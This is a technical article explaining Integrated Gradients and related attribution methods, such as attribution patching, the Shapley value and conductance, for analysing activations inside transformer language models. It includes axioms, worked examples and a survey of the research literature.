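# Integrated Gradients for analysing the internal behaviour of transformer language models

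## The parts of a transformer and the question attribution asks

Integrated Gradients (IG) divides a neural network's output among the variables that produced it. The user chooses a reference point, called the baseline, and IG gives each variable an attribution score, which is its share of the change in output between the baseline and the actual input. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced the method in 2017 for inputs such as the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence. Researchers have since applied it inside transformer language models such as GPT and Llama, where the variables are the intermediate numbers the network computes between prompt and prediction. To interpret a score, a reader needs to know which of these numbers it belongs to.

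### From a prompt to a logit

Given the prompt "Tokyo is the capital of", a competent model continues with "Japan". The model first splits the text into tokens, its basic units. One token per word is a fair assumption for this prompt, but tokenisers differ. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model then looks up a vector of $d$ numbers for each token. In GPT-2 XL, a small model by today's standards, $d$ is 1,600 (Nanda, *Attribution Patching*). The Tokyo prompt therefore becomes five vectors of 1,600 numbers each, and 48 layers update them one after another. Any number or vector that the network computes along the way is an activation.

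A layer adds to each vector instead of replacing it. Write $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$ as it enters a layer, and $X$ for the vectors at all positions together. In a decoder, the kind of transformer that predicts the next token from the earlier ones, a typical layer computes

$$z_i = x_i + \mathrm{ATTN}_i(\mathrm{LN}(X)), \qquad y_i = z_i + \mathrm{FF}(\mathrm{LN}(z_i)).$$

ATTN is attention, FF is the feed-forward layer (many papers call it the MLP) and LN is layer normalisation. The residual connection carries the old vector forward and adds to it. The running total at one position, from the first layer to the last, is the residual stream. Attention heads and FF neurons each add their own vector to this total, so *Weight Patching* (2026) treats them as the same kind of component.

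Normalisation keeps the numbers in a steady range. LN subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, then rescales and shifts each coordinate by learned amounts. The equations above apply LN before each block, an order called Pre-LN, which GPT-2 uses. BERT, an older model that fills in masked words, normalises after each addition (Post-LN). *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) studies models of both kinds, so the difference matters there.

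Attention is the only part of the layer that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads, 25 per layer in GPT-2 XL, which run in parallel with separate weights. Head $h$ multiplies the normalised vector at each position by three learned matrices and so gets a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. For position $i$ it takes the dot product of the query there with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$. A softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum, turns these products into positive attention weights that add up to 1:

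$$A^h_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q^h_i \cdot k^h_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \text{output of head } h \text{ at } i = \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, v^h_j W^h_O.$$

Here $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $W^h_O$ is a matrix that converts the weighted average of the value vectors back to length $d$. At the last position of the Tokyo prompt, "of", a head might have a weight of 0.70 on "Tokyo", 0.15 on "capital" and 0.05 on each of the other three tokens. Its output would then come mainly from the value vector at "Tokyo", unless that vector had a very small norm.

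The causal mask, which is the restriction to $j \le i$, prevents tokens after "Tokyo" from affecting the vector at "Tokyo". That vector is therefore the same whether the correct completion is the country, the mayor or the population. Any step that combines "Tokyo" with "capital of" must happen at a later position.

The feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the normalised vector by a matrix $W_1$, applies a nonlinear function $g$ to each coordinate, and multiplies the result by a second matrix $W_2$:

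$$u_i = g(\mathrm{LN}(z_i)W_1 + b_1), \qquad \mathrm{FF}(\mathrm{LN}(z_i)) = u_i W_2 + b_2,$$

where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are learned constants. A neuron is one coordinate of $u_i$. Its contribution to the residual stream is its activation times one fixed row of $W_2$, so a neuron that is strongly active at "Tokyo" adds a large multiple of its row to the vector there. (Newer models such as Llama 3.1 compute $u_i$ with an extra multiplication, a gate, but the neuron sits at the same place, just before the last matrix.) In GPT-2 XL $u_i$ has $4d$, or 6,400, coordinates. The two FF matrices therefore hold about $8d^2$ weights against $4d^2$ for the attention matrices, which agrees with the two-thirds share of a layer's parameters that Kobayashi and colleagues give for typical transformers.

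After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector at each position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 of them in GPT-2. A softmax over the logits gives probabilities. If the logit of "Japan" at the last position is 15 and that of "China" is 12, "Japan" is about twenty times as probable, since $e^3 \approx 20$. An attribution method divides up a single number, called its target. On this prompt the target could be the "Japan" logit, the probability of "Japan", or the difference between the logits of "Japan" and another answer.

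### Gradients

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.00 on the Tokyo prompt. Raising it to 2.01 and recomputing all the activations that depend on it raises the "Japan" logit from 15.00 to 15.03, three times as much as the activation rose. For a small enough change, that ratio is the gradient of the logit with respect to the neuron. It is the slope of the curve of the logit plotted against the neuron's activation, measured at the neuron's actual activation. A gradient of zero means that small changes to the activation don't affect the logit, and a negative gradient means that a small increase lowers it.

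A function of many variables has one slope for each variable, and the word "gradient" also covers the whole list. Software computes the list by backpropagation, which starts from the target and works backwards through the layers, multiplying slopes. A neuron in layer 10 affects the logit only through later parts of the model, so once the slopes for those parts are known, the neuron's slope takes little extra work to compute. Nanda estimates that one backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes. Training uses the same procedure to find slopes with respect to the model's weights. Interpretability researchers keep the weights fixed and compute slopes with respect to activations.

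### Credit, intervention and mechanism

Researchers ask at least three different questions about a model that answers "Japan", and the answers are easy to confuse with one another.

An attribution method divides the difference between a model's output on a prompt and its output at a baseline among inputs or internal components. In an invented example, the "Japan" logit is 15 on the prompt and 6 at the baseline, and the method might credit 6 of the 9 points to "Tokyo", 2 to "capital" and 1 to the other tokens. It could instead divide the 9 points among the 6,400 neurons of one FF layer, or among all the heads. Sources differ on what the term covers. Bau Lab's course page *Week 7* uses "attribution" only for input tokens, while Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use "causal attribution" for the measured effect of changing an internal component. The second usage blurs a useful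 distinction, because the effects of separate changes need not add up to the total difference the way shares of it do.

An intervention changes a unit so that we can measure the effect on the target. The simplest intervention, ablation, overwrites an activation with a fixed value. Zero ablation of the neuron above would set it to 0 on the Tokyo prompt and rerun the rest of the network. Mean ablation would instead set it to its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider this slightly more principled in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, since zero has no special meaning for most activations. With either method, the result is hard to interpret when a unit carries several pieces of information. If ablating an FF layer at "Tokyo" ruins the answer, the layer may have supplied the country, or only the fact that the text is English and about a place.

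Activation patching is more selective. It takes the replacement value from another prompt, here "Paris is the capital of":

1. Run the model on the Paris prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Tokyo prompt and note the logits of "Japan" and "France".
3. Run it on the Tokyo prompt again, with one activation overwritten by the saved one, and see how far the logits have moved towards "France".

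The two prompts have the same language, grammar and target relation, so a large shift points to a unit that encodes which city is named. But this close match also means that the test misses every unit that behaves the same on both prompts. For example, a head that represents "the answer is a country" would show no effect, even if the model depended on it heavily.

The direction of the patch also matters. Putting a Paris activation into the Tokyo run tests whether the original activation was necessary for "Japan", while putting a Tokyo activation into the Paris run tests whether it is sufficient to produce "Japan". Heimersheim and Nanda show with small logical circuits that these tests can disagree. If two heads both carry the city's identity to the last position and either is enough by itself, patching one of them in the Tokyo run changes nothing because the other still works. A researcher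 might conclude that neither matters, but patching in the opposite direction, into the Paris run, identifies both. If the answer needs both heads together, the necessity test identifies each of them, but the sufficiency test identifies neither when run on one head at a time. Redundancy occurs in real models, where some "backup" heads become active only after an ablation has disabled the head that normally does the job.

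The third question is what mechanism, or series of steps, the model carries out. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) proposed an answer for prompts of this type in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), using about 1,200 factual queries that each model answered correctly. Applied to the Tokyo prompt, their account has three steps. Early FF layers add facts about the city, including its country, to the vector at "Tokyo". Information about the relation, "capital of", reaches the last position. Attention heads in the upper layers then extract the matching fact from the vector at "Tokyo" and add it to the vector at "of".

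Part of the evidence for this comes from interventions. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens lowered it by 35% to 45%, but the effect came at earlier layers, which is the evidence for the order of the steps. They also ran the vector at the last subject token through the unembedding, as if it were a final output, and found that in the upper layers close to half of its top 50 tokens were related to the subject. The account does not cover every case, since the extraction by heads appeared in about 70% of predictions, and both models are old. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report a similar result for the newer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On questions where the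 model must get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, they found small sets of neurons that carry the city-to-state step, and changing those neurons' activations changed the answer.

Attribution scores for input tokens cannot settle a question like this. Suppose instead that a head copies only the identity "Tokyo" to the last position and an FF layer there looks up the country. "Tokyo" would receive most of the credit under both this alternative and the account above. Scores for internal units should distinguish the two, because early FF neurons at "Tokyo" should receive credit under the account above and late FF neurons at "of" under the alternative. This is a large part of the appeal of attribution inside the network. But the scores would still show only where the computation happens, not what it is. Nanda makes the same point about patching, which he says tracks how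 information flows through the network and not what computation the network does with it.

### The cost of testing units one at a time

Interventions measure effects directly, so the main reason to use slopes instead is to save computation. Each patch needs its own forward pass. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons across its 48 layers, and each neuron has a separate activation at each of the five positions in the Tokyo prompt, so patching them all would take about 1.5 million forward passes for a single pair of prompts. For a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2022, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations.

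Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all these effects at once. It multiplies the change that a patch would make to an activation by the slope of the target with respect to that activation. If the neuron with slope 3 has an activation of 2.0 on the Tokyo prompt and 0.5 on the Paris prompt, patching it should change the "Japan" logit by roughly $(0.5 - 2.0) \times 3 = -4.5$. The activations come from two forward passes, one on each prompt, and all the slopes come from one backward pass. For every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, Nanda estimates that this takes about 30,000 times less computation than patching each one separately.

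The estimate is exact only if the slope stays the same from 2.0 to 0.5. Nanda found the approximation decent for small pieces, such as the output of one head, but bad for whole residual-stream vectors, where a patch changes much more. He recommends using the method to generate hypotheses and then checking them with slower experiments. Kramár and colleagues do this by ranking units by the estimate and then actually patching the top ones. Patching exposes units whose estimates were too high, but a unit whose estimate was wrongly close to zero ranks too low to be patched.

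Attention produces this kind of error. When a head's weight on "Tokyo" is already close to 1, the softmax is nearly flat, so a small change to the query barely changes the weight and the slope is close to zero. Yet replacing the query with the one from another prompt might change the weight a lot. Kramár and colleagues fix this case by recomputing the softmax with the new query or key and using slopes only for the steps after it. IG handles the problem more generally by averaging the slope over many points between the two values.

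## How Integrated Gradients works and what it guarantees

A network with a single variable is enough to show the error that IG corrects. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the function

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

ReLU is a common nonlinear function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. So $f$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for larger $x$. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and only $x$ could have raised it, so $x$ should get a score of 1. But $f$ is flat at 2, so multiplying the slope there by the change in $x$ gives $0 \times 2 = 0$.

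### Averaging the slope

IG measures the slope all the way from the baseline to the input. For a target $F$, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the score of variable $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves in a straight line from the baseline ($\alpha = 0$) to the input ($\alpha = 1$), and all variables change together. The partial derivative is the slope of the target with respect to variable $i$ at that point. Since $\alpha$ covers an interval of length 1, the integral is the average of these slopes. The factor in front of the integral is the total change in the variable, so a variable with the same value at the baseline and the input always gets a score of 0.

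In the example, the point on the path is $2\alpha$. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the average slope is 1/2 and the IG score is $2 \times 1/2 = 1$. Potts (2022) ran both calculations in a Stanford course notebook and got 0 for gradient times input and 1 for IG.

For a real network nobody can solve the integral by hand, so software replaces it with a sum over $m$ points:

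$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

This version takes the slope at the right end of each step. On the example it gives:

| Steps | Points on the path | Slopes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.67, 1.33, 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6, 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.8 |

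With one step, the formula uses only the slope at the input. If the baseline is zero, this is the same as gradient times input. If the baseline is the activation from the other prompt, it is the same as attribution patching, apart from the sign. More steps bring the score closer to 1, and 101 steps give 0.99. Taking the slope at the left end of each step instead leads to overestimates, such as 1.2 with five steps.

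Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the approximation within 5%, though a strongly nonlinear translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Each step takes one gradient computation. They recommend adding up the scores, comparing the total with the change in the target, and using more steps if the two differ. In the example, one step fails this check because the score is 0 and the change is 1. But the check can miss errors that cancel. The function $f(x_1) - f(x_2)$ is 0 at both $(0, 0)$ and $(2, 2)$, and the correct scores are 1 and −1. One step gives 0 and 0, which add up to the right total, so it also helps to check that the individual scores stop changing much as steps are added.

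### The axioms

How would anyone know that a set of scores is right? A common test deletes the pixels with the highest scores and measures how far the output drops. But the output may drop because the damaged image looks like nothing in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues write that every such test they could think of mixed up errors of the attribution method with effects of the altered data or faults of the model. They chose instead to write down properties that any reasonable method should have, which they call axioms:

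- *Sensitivity*: if the input and the baseline differ in one variable and the outputs differ, that variable gets a nonzero score.
- *Implementation invariance*: two networks that have the same output for every input get the same scores.
- *Completeness*: the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.
- *Linearity*: the scores for $aF + bG$ are $a$ times the scores for $F$ plus $b$ times the scores for $G$.
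- *Dummy*: a variable that the function does not depend on gets 0.
- *Symmetry*: if swapping two variables never changes the output, and the two are equal at the input and equal at the baseline, they get equal scores.

Gradient times input fails the sensitivity test on the example above. IG passes all six, and most of the proofs are short. For completeness, let $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the target at a given point of the path. By the chain rule,

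$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}.$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 shows that $g(1) - g(0)$, which is $F(x) - F(x')$, equals the sum of the IG scores. Sensitivity follows, because if only one variable differs between $x'$ and $x$, all the others get 0 and that one gets the whole difference. Linearity holds because the slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes, and a dummy variable gets 0 because its slope is 0 everywhere. Symmetry holds because two variables that start equal and end equal stay equal along a straight line, and a function symmetric in them has the same slope in both wherever they are equal, so they get the same score.

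The completeness proof assumes that the slopes exist. Sundararajan and colleagues require a continuous function that is differentiable almost everywhere, but Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this condition is too weak. Cantor's staircase is a continuous curve that climbs from 0 to 1 with a slope of 0 almost everywhere, so IG would give it a score of 0 instead of 1. A more realistic case is $\max(x_1, x_2)$, which has no partial derivatives where $x_1 = x_2$. The straight path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ lies entirely on such points. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for functions with limited steepness (Lipschitz functions) that are differentiable at almost every point of the path. Ordinary networks have limited steepness on any bounded region, so the proof fails only if the path runs along a kink. Smooth activation functions such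 as swish have no kinks.

Implementation invariance separates IG from two older methods, DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation. Both avoid the saturation error by replacing slopes with ratios of finite changes, and they pass credit back through the network one layer at a time. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them with IG on two networks,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big),$$

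which have the same output for every input. Between the baseline $(0, 0)$ and the input $(3, 1)$ the output rises from 0 to 1. IG gives 1.5 to $x_1$ and −0.5 to $x_2$ in both networks. DeepLift agrees on the first network but gives 2 and −1 on the second. The disagreement comes from the outer ReLU. In the first network its input goes from −1 to 1, so only half of the change gets through, and in the second it goes from 0 to 1, so all of it does. Whether someone studying mechanisms would want a method to ignore such differences is another matter.

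### Other paths, and cost sharing

The straight line is only one way to get from the baseline to the input. Let $\gamma(t)$ be any path that starts at $x'$ when $t = 0$ and ends at $x$ when $t = 1$. The corresponding path method gives variable $i$ the score

$$A^\gamma_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i}\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt.$$

A path method's attribution to variable $i$ is the total change in the target that comes from moving that variable along the path. Every path method is complete, by the same argument as before, but different paths divide the total differently among the variables.

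Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with the product $x_1x_2$ and paths from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$. With $x_1$ on the horizontal axis and $x_2$ on the vertical axis, the score of $x_1$ is the area under the path in the unit square, and the score of $x_2$ is the area above it. The diagonal path gives each input a score of 1/2. A path that runs along the bottom of the square and then up the right-hand side gives $x_1$ a score of 0 and $x_2$ a score of 1, because the product stays at 0 while $x_1$ increases and grows only once $x_2$ does.

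Economists had studied the same problem long before, as a question of how to share costs. Suppose several towns use one reservoir, $x_i$ is the demand of town $i$, and $F(x)$ is the total cost. The method of Aumann and Shapley (1974) raises all demands proportionally from zero to their full size and, at each point along the way, charges each town for the cost that its own increase adds. This is IG with a baseline of zero. Much of the theory behind IG comes from this literature, including the assumption that costs never fall when demand rises, which later caused problems.

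### The Shapley value

The best-known rival to IG also comes from the theory of cost sharing. The Shapley value switches the variables from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, and records how much the target changes at each switch. A variable's score is its average contribution over all possible orders. With two variables,

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[F(x_1, x'_2) - F(x'_1, x'_2)\big] + \tfrac12\big[F(x_1, x_2) - F(x'_1, x_2)\big].$$

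Sundararajan and colleagues compare IG with the Shapley value on $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$. The output rises from 0 to 1. On the straight path, $x_1$ is the smaller variable, so the slope is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, and IG gives scores of 1 and 0. The Shapley value changes one variable at a time and averages over the two orders. In either order, the first change leaves the output at 0 because the other variable is still 0, and the second raises it to 1, so each variable gets a score of 1/2.

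Both answers make sense. At $(1, 3)$ a small change in $x_2$ has no effect, because $x_1$ alone limits the output. But resetting either input to 0 would bring the output down to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result to the other is "somewhat subjective". The example shows that a unit can have an IG score of 0 even when ablating it would reduce the output to 0.

*Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) shows that Integrated Gradients (IG) and Baseline Shapley give identical scores when the function is a sum of separate terms, one per variable, or a plain product such as $x_1x_2x_3$. They differ on $x_1x_2^2$. With a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 1)$, Baseline Shapley gives 1/2 to each variable, while IG gives 1/3 to $x_1$ and 2/3 to $x_2$, in proportion to the exponents. Feng and colleagues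 also fitted small ReLU networks to 10,000 simulated data points, compared the two methods on 100 inputs, and judged the differences to be modest. This is weak evidence about large networks, because the simulated functions had only five or eight variables.

Cost is a strong practical argument for IG. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 variables, and following just one order through them takes about 10,000 runs of the network, against 20 to 300 gradient computations for IG. The intermediate inputs are also unusual ones, with some pixels from the image and the rest from the baseline. (Points on the straight path need not resemble real data either.)

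*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that there are several versions of the Shapley value, whose scores depend on what it means to switch a variable off. Baseline Shapley, the version above, replaces the variable with its baseline value. Another version averages the model's output over the data points that match the input on the variables that are switched on. If two variables are correlated in the data, this second version can give credit to one that the model never uses. In a linear model of diabetes progression, it gave nonzero scores to seven of the ten variables that had no effect on the prediction, while Baseline Shapley gave them 0.

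### Is IG the only method that satisfies the axioms?

*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) restates the classical theorem that, for games in which each player either joins or stays out, the Shapley value is the only method that satisfies linearity, dummy, efficiency (the counterpart of completeness) and anonymity (a form of symmetry). A network's variables can also take values between "in" and "out", and the target changes as they do. Similar axioms then allow several methods, as the min example shows.

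Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that IG is, in a sense, unique. They cited a theorem by the economist Eric Friedman (2004) for the claim that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. They then argued that IG is the only path method that also preserves symmetry. They made an exception for averages over several paths, such as the Shapley value.

Lerma and Lucas found a gap in the second step. The symmetry axiom applies only if two variables have equal values at the baseline and equal values at the input, so a method can satisfy it by using a straight path in those cases and a curved one in all others. They give a formula for such a path. Their path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 0.5)$ is curved. For the function $x_1x_2$, it gives the variables scores of about 0.23 and 0.27, while IG gives each 0.25. Lerma and Lucas call the construction artificial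 and see no reason to prefer it to a straight line.

Researchers have also proposed curved paths for practical reasons. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts the path to the model to reduce noise, and includes a proof that the method preserves symmetry. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) claims that paths following a curved geometry also preserve symmetry. It cites the 2017 theorem, but adds that other paths may preserve symmetry for a specific function. However, a path that depends on the model can break linearity, because $F$, $G$ and $F + G$ may each get a different path.

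The first step has a deeper problem. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, went back to Friedman's theorem and found that it covers only cost functions that never decrease and methods that never give negative shares. A network's output can fall as a variable rises, so negative scores must be possible. Their counterexample uses $x_1x_2$ again, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 0)$. The path takes a detour:

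1. From $(0, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ the product stays at 0, and $x_2$ gets nothing.
2. From $(0, 1)$ to $(1, 1)$ the product rises to 1, and $x_1$ gets 1.
3. From $(1, 1)$ to $(1, 0)$ the product falls back to 0, and $x_2$ gets −1.

The resulting scores, 1 and −1, satisfy all four axioms in the first step. But $x_1x_2$ never decreases on this square as either variable increases, so a negative score cannot come from a monotone path, which moves each variable in only one direction, or from an average of such paths. The detour method also violates sensitivity in general, because it gives $x_2$ credit even though $x_2$ is the same in the baseline and the input. The counterexample is still a path method in the broad sense, and Lundstrom and colleagues leave open whether the 2017 claim holds if paths with detours are allowed.

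Their repair is an extra axiom, non-decreasing positivity. If the output never falls as the variables move from their baseline values towards their actual ones, no score may be negative. With linearity, dummy and completeness, this leaves exactly the averages of monotone path methods, at least for smooth functions, and with further conditions for ReLU networks. IG belongs to this class, but so does the Shapley value, so singling out IG takes more. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, prove several ways of doing it:

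| Methods under comparison | Assumptions that leave only IG |
|---|---|
| Methods that use one monotone path | Symmetry and affine scale invariance |
| All methods with a baseline | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality |
| All methods with a baseline | Linearity, completeness, dummy and symmetric monotonicity (plus non-decreasing positivity for ReLU networks) |
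| All methods with a baseline, on analytic (very smooth) functions | A rule for products of powers, and continuity under polynomial approximation |

Affine scale invariance means that attributions don't depend on units, so a temperature gets the same score in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. This closes the gap that Lerma and Lucas found. Rescaling can turn any baseline and input that differ in every variable into $(0, \dots, 0)$ and $(1, \dots, 1)$, so the path between any such pair must be a rescaled copy of the path between these two points. All variables have equal values at each of the two points, so symmetry forces the path between them to be straight, and rescaling keeps it straight for every other such pair.

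Proportionality requires each variable's score to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the variables and the baseline is zero. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(1, 3)$, the total is 64, and IG divides it into 16 and 48. The Shapley value gives 19 and 45, which violates the axiom. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that the axiom looks more natural for investors who share a return than for the inputs of a model. It fits the inside of a transformer better, because heads and FF layers add their outputs to the residual stream, and later layers receive only the sum.

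Symmetric monotonicity requires that if the slope of $F$ in one variable is nowhere larger than the slope of $G$ in another, the first variable's score per unit of change is no larger than the second's. The rule for products of powers divides credit in proportion to the exponents, as IG does for $x_1x_2^2$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn support this rule with the example $x_1^{100}x_2$, where IG gives $x_1$ a share of 100/101 and the Shapley value gives it half. They find the equal split naive, but it has some justification, because setting either variable to 0 makes the product 0.

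These theorems are sound, but each needs an assumption that a reasonable person could reject. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that a single best attribution method exists. They think the special axioms show when IG is preferable.

### Which errors remain possible

Sundararajan and colleagues conclude that the axiomatic approach rules out artefacts of the attribution method, which leaves the data and the network as possible sources of strange scores. In one of their examples, they applied IG to a network that classifies questions by the type of answer needed. For a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley, the word "charles" received credit for the prediction that the answer was yes or no. By the dummy axiom, this score means that the network's output depends on that word's vector somewhere on the path from the baseline to the input, so the odd association is in the network.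 But the size of the score also depends on the baseline and the path, and the axioms give no basis for choosing a baseline because they hold for all of them.

They don't guarantee stable scores either. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$, IG gives all the credit to $x_1$ at $(1, 1.01)$ and all of it to $x_2$ at $(1.01, 1)$, although the output is 1 in both cases. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that ReLU and max functions can make IG scores jump like this, and that the scores change gradually if the network's gradient does.

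In *Robust Attribution Regularization*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) made small changes to a picture of a flower, chosen to disturb an image classifier's IG scores without changing its prediction. Only 0.1% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels were the same before and after. For models trained to keep IG scores stable, the overlap on this picture was about 60%. The changes were deliberate attacks, so the scores may be much more stable on ordinary inputs, but none of the axioms rules out such large changes.

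IG scores give little information about how variables interact, a limit that Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge. For example, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 1)$, IG gives each variable a score of 1/2 for both the product $x_1x_2$ and the average $(x_1 + x_2)/2$. Yet the product is nonzero only when both variables are nonzero, while each variable contributes separately to the average.

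## Applying Integrated Gradients to units inside the network

The original method scores a network's inputs. In a language model, these are the coordinates of the token vectors, which the user can move along any path. A neuron in layer 10 is harder to score because the input determines its activation. One option is to move the input and let the neuron's activation change as a result. Another is to overwrite the activation directly, which requires deciding how to treat the other neurons. Researchers have made different choices, often under the same name, and the scores differ even in a tiny network.

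Take a network with one input $x$, two hidden units and their product as output:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = x^3, \qquad F = h_1h_2.$$

As $x$ goes from its baseline of 0 to its actual value of 1, both hidden units and the output also go from 0 to 1. How much of the output's change is due to $h_1$, and how much to $h_2$?

### Conductance: moving the input

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, keep IG's path through the inputs and count the part of the gradient that flows through the unit. By the chain rule, the slope of the output with respect to an input is a sum over the units of a hidden layer:

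$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

Putting only the term for unit $j$ into the IG formula, and adding up over the inputs, gives the unit's conductance:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,$$

with all slopes taken at the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. In this form the method needs the slope of every unit with respect to every input. Dhamdhere and colleagues report that their implementation scaled badly, and they limited one experiment to 100 images because of it.

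Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a much cheaper form of the same quantity. Each input changes at the rate $x_i - x'_i$ as $\alpha$ grows, so the sum of $(x_i - x'_i)\,\partial h_j/\partial x_i$ over the inputs is simply the rate at which $h_j$ changes. Therefore

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{dh_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha \;\approx\; \sum_{k=1}^m \frac{\partial F(x^{(k)})}{\partial h_j}\,\Big(h_j(x^{(k)}) - h_j(x^{(k-1)})\Big),$$

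where $x^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th of $m$ evenly spaced points on the path. At each point the software multiplies the current slope by the change in the unit since the previous point. With $m$ backward passes, this scores every unit in every layer. Shrikumar and colleagues call this Neuron Integrated Gradients, and *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) applies it under that name to a model that ranks search results.

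In the example, the slope of the output with respect to $h_1$ is $h_2 = x^3$, and $h_1$ grows at a rate of 1. The slope with respect to $h_2$ is $h_1 = x$, and $h_2$ grows at a rate of $3x^2$. So

$$\mathrm{Cond}_1 = \int_0^1 x^3\,dx = \tfrac14, \qquad \mathrm{Cond}_2 = \int_0^1 x\cdot 3x^2\,dx = \tfrac34.$$

The unit $h_2$ gets more attribution because it grows mostly late in the path, when $h_1$ is already large and each increase in $h_2$ has a large effect on the output.

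The two scores add up to 1. In general, the conductances of one layer add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, because the chain rule splits each input's IG score among the units of the layer. In a transformer, this is true only if the layer includes everything that carries information upwards. The neurons of one FF layer are not enough, since the residual connection goes around them. Their conductances add up to the part of the change that passes through that FF layer, and the rest passes through the residual stream beside it. Adding up conductances from different layers makes little sense, because if a neuron in layer 3 acts on the output through a neuron in layer 10, both get credit for the same change.

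Dhamdhere and colleagues compare conductance with three simpler scores: the activation, the activation times the gradient, and "internal influence", which averages the slope of the output with respect to the unit along the path, without multiplying by the unit's change. Internal influence can have the wrong sign. If $h = -x$ and $F = h$, then moving $x$ from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1. Conductance is −1, which matches this change, but internal influence is +1 because the average slope with respect to $h$ is +1.

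Dhamdhere and colleagues also tested the scores on an image classifier. For each of 100 images, they took the ten filters with the highest scores (a filter is a group of neurons that look for the same pattern in different places) and ablated them one at a time. The correlation between score and ablation effect was 0.92 for gradient times activation, 0.79 for conductance, 0.49 for internal influence and 0.07 for the activation. They had expected gradient times activation to do best because removing one filter at a time is much like taking a discrete gradient. That seems right, but the result still matters to anyone who wants to predict the effects of single ablations. In another test, they chose a few filters by each score and trained a classifier on those filters alone. Conductance did best in this test. With five filters, its average accuracy over four tasks was 69%, against 57% for gradient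 times activation. With 20 filters, the figures were 88% and 84%.

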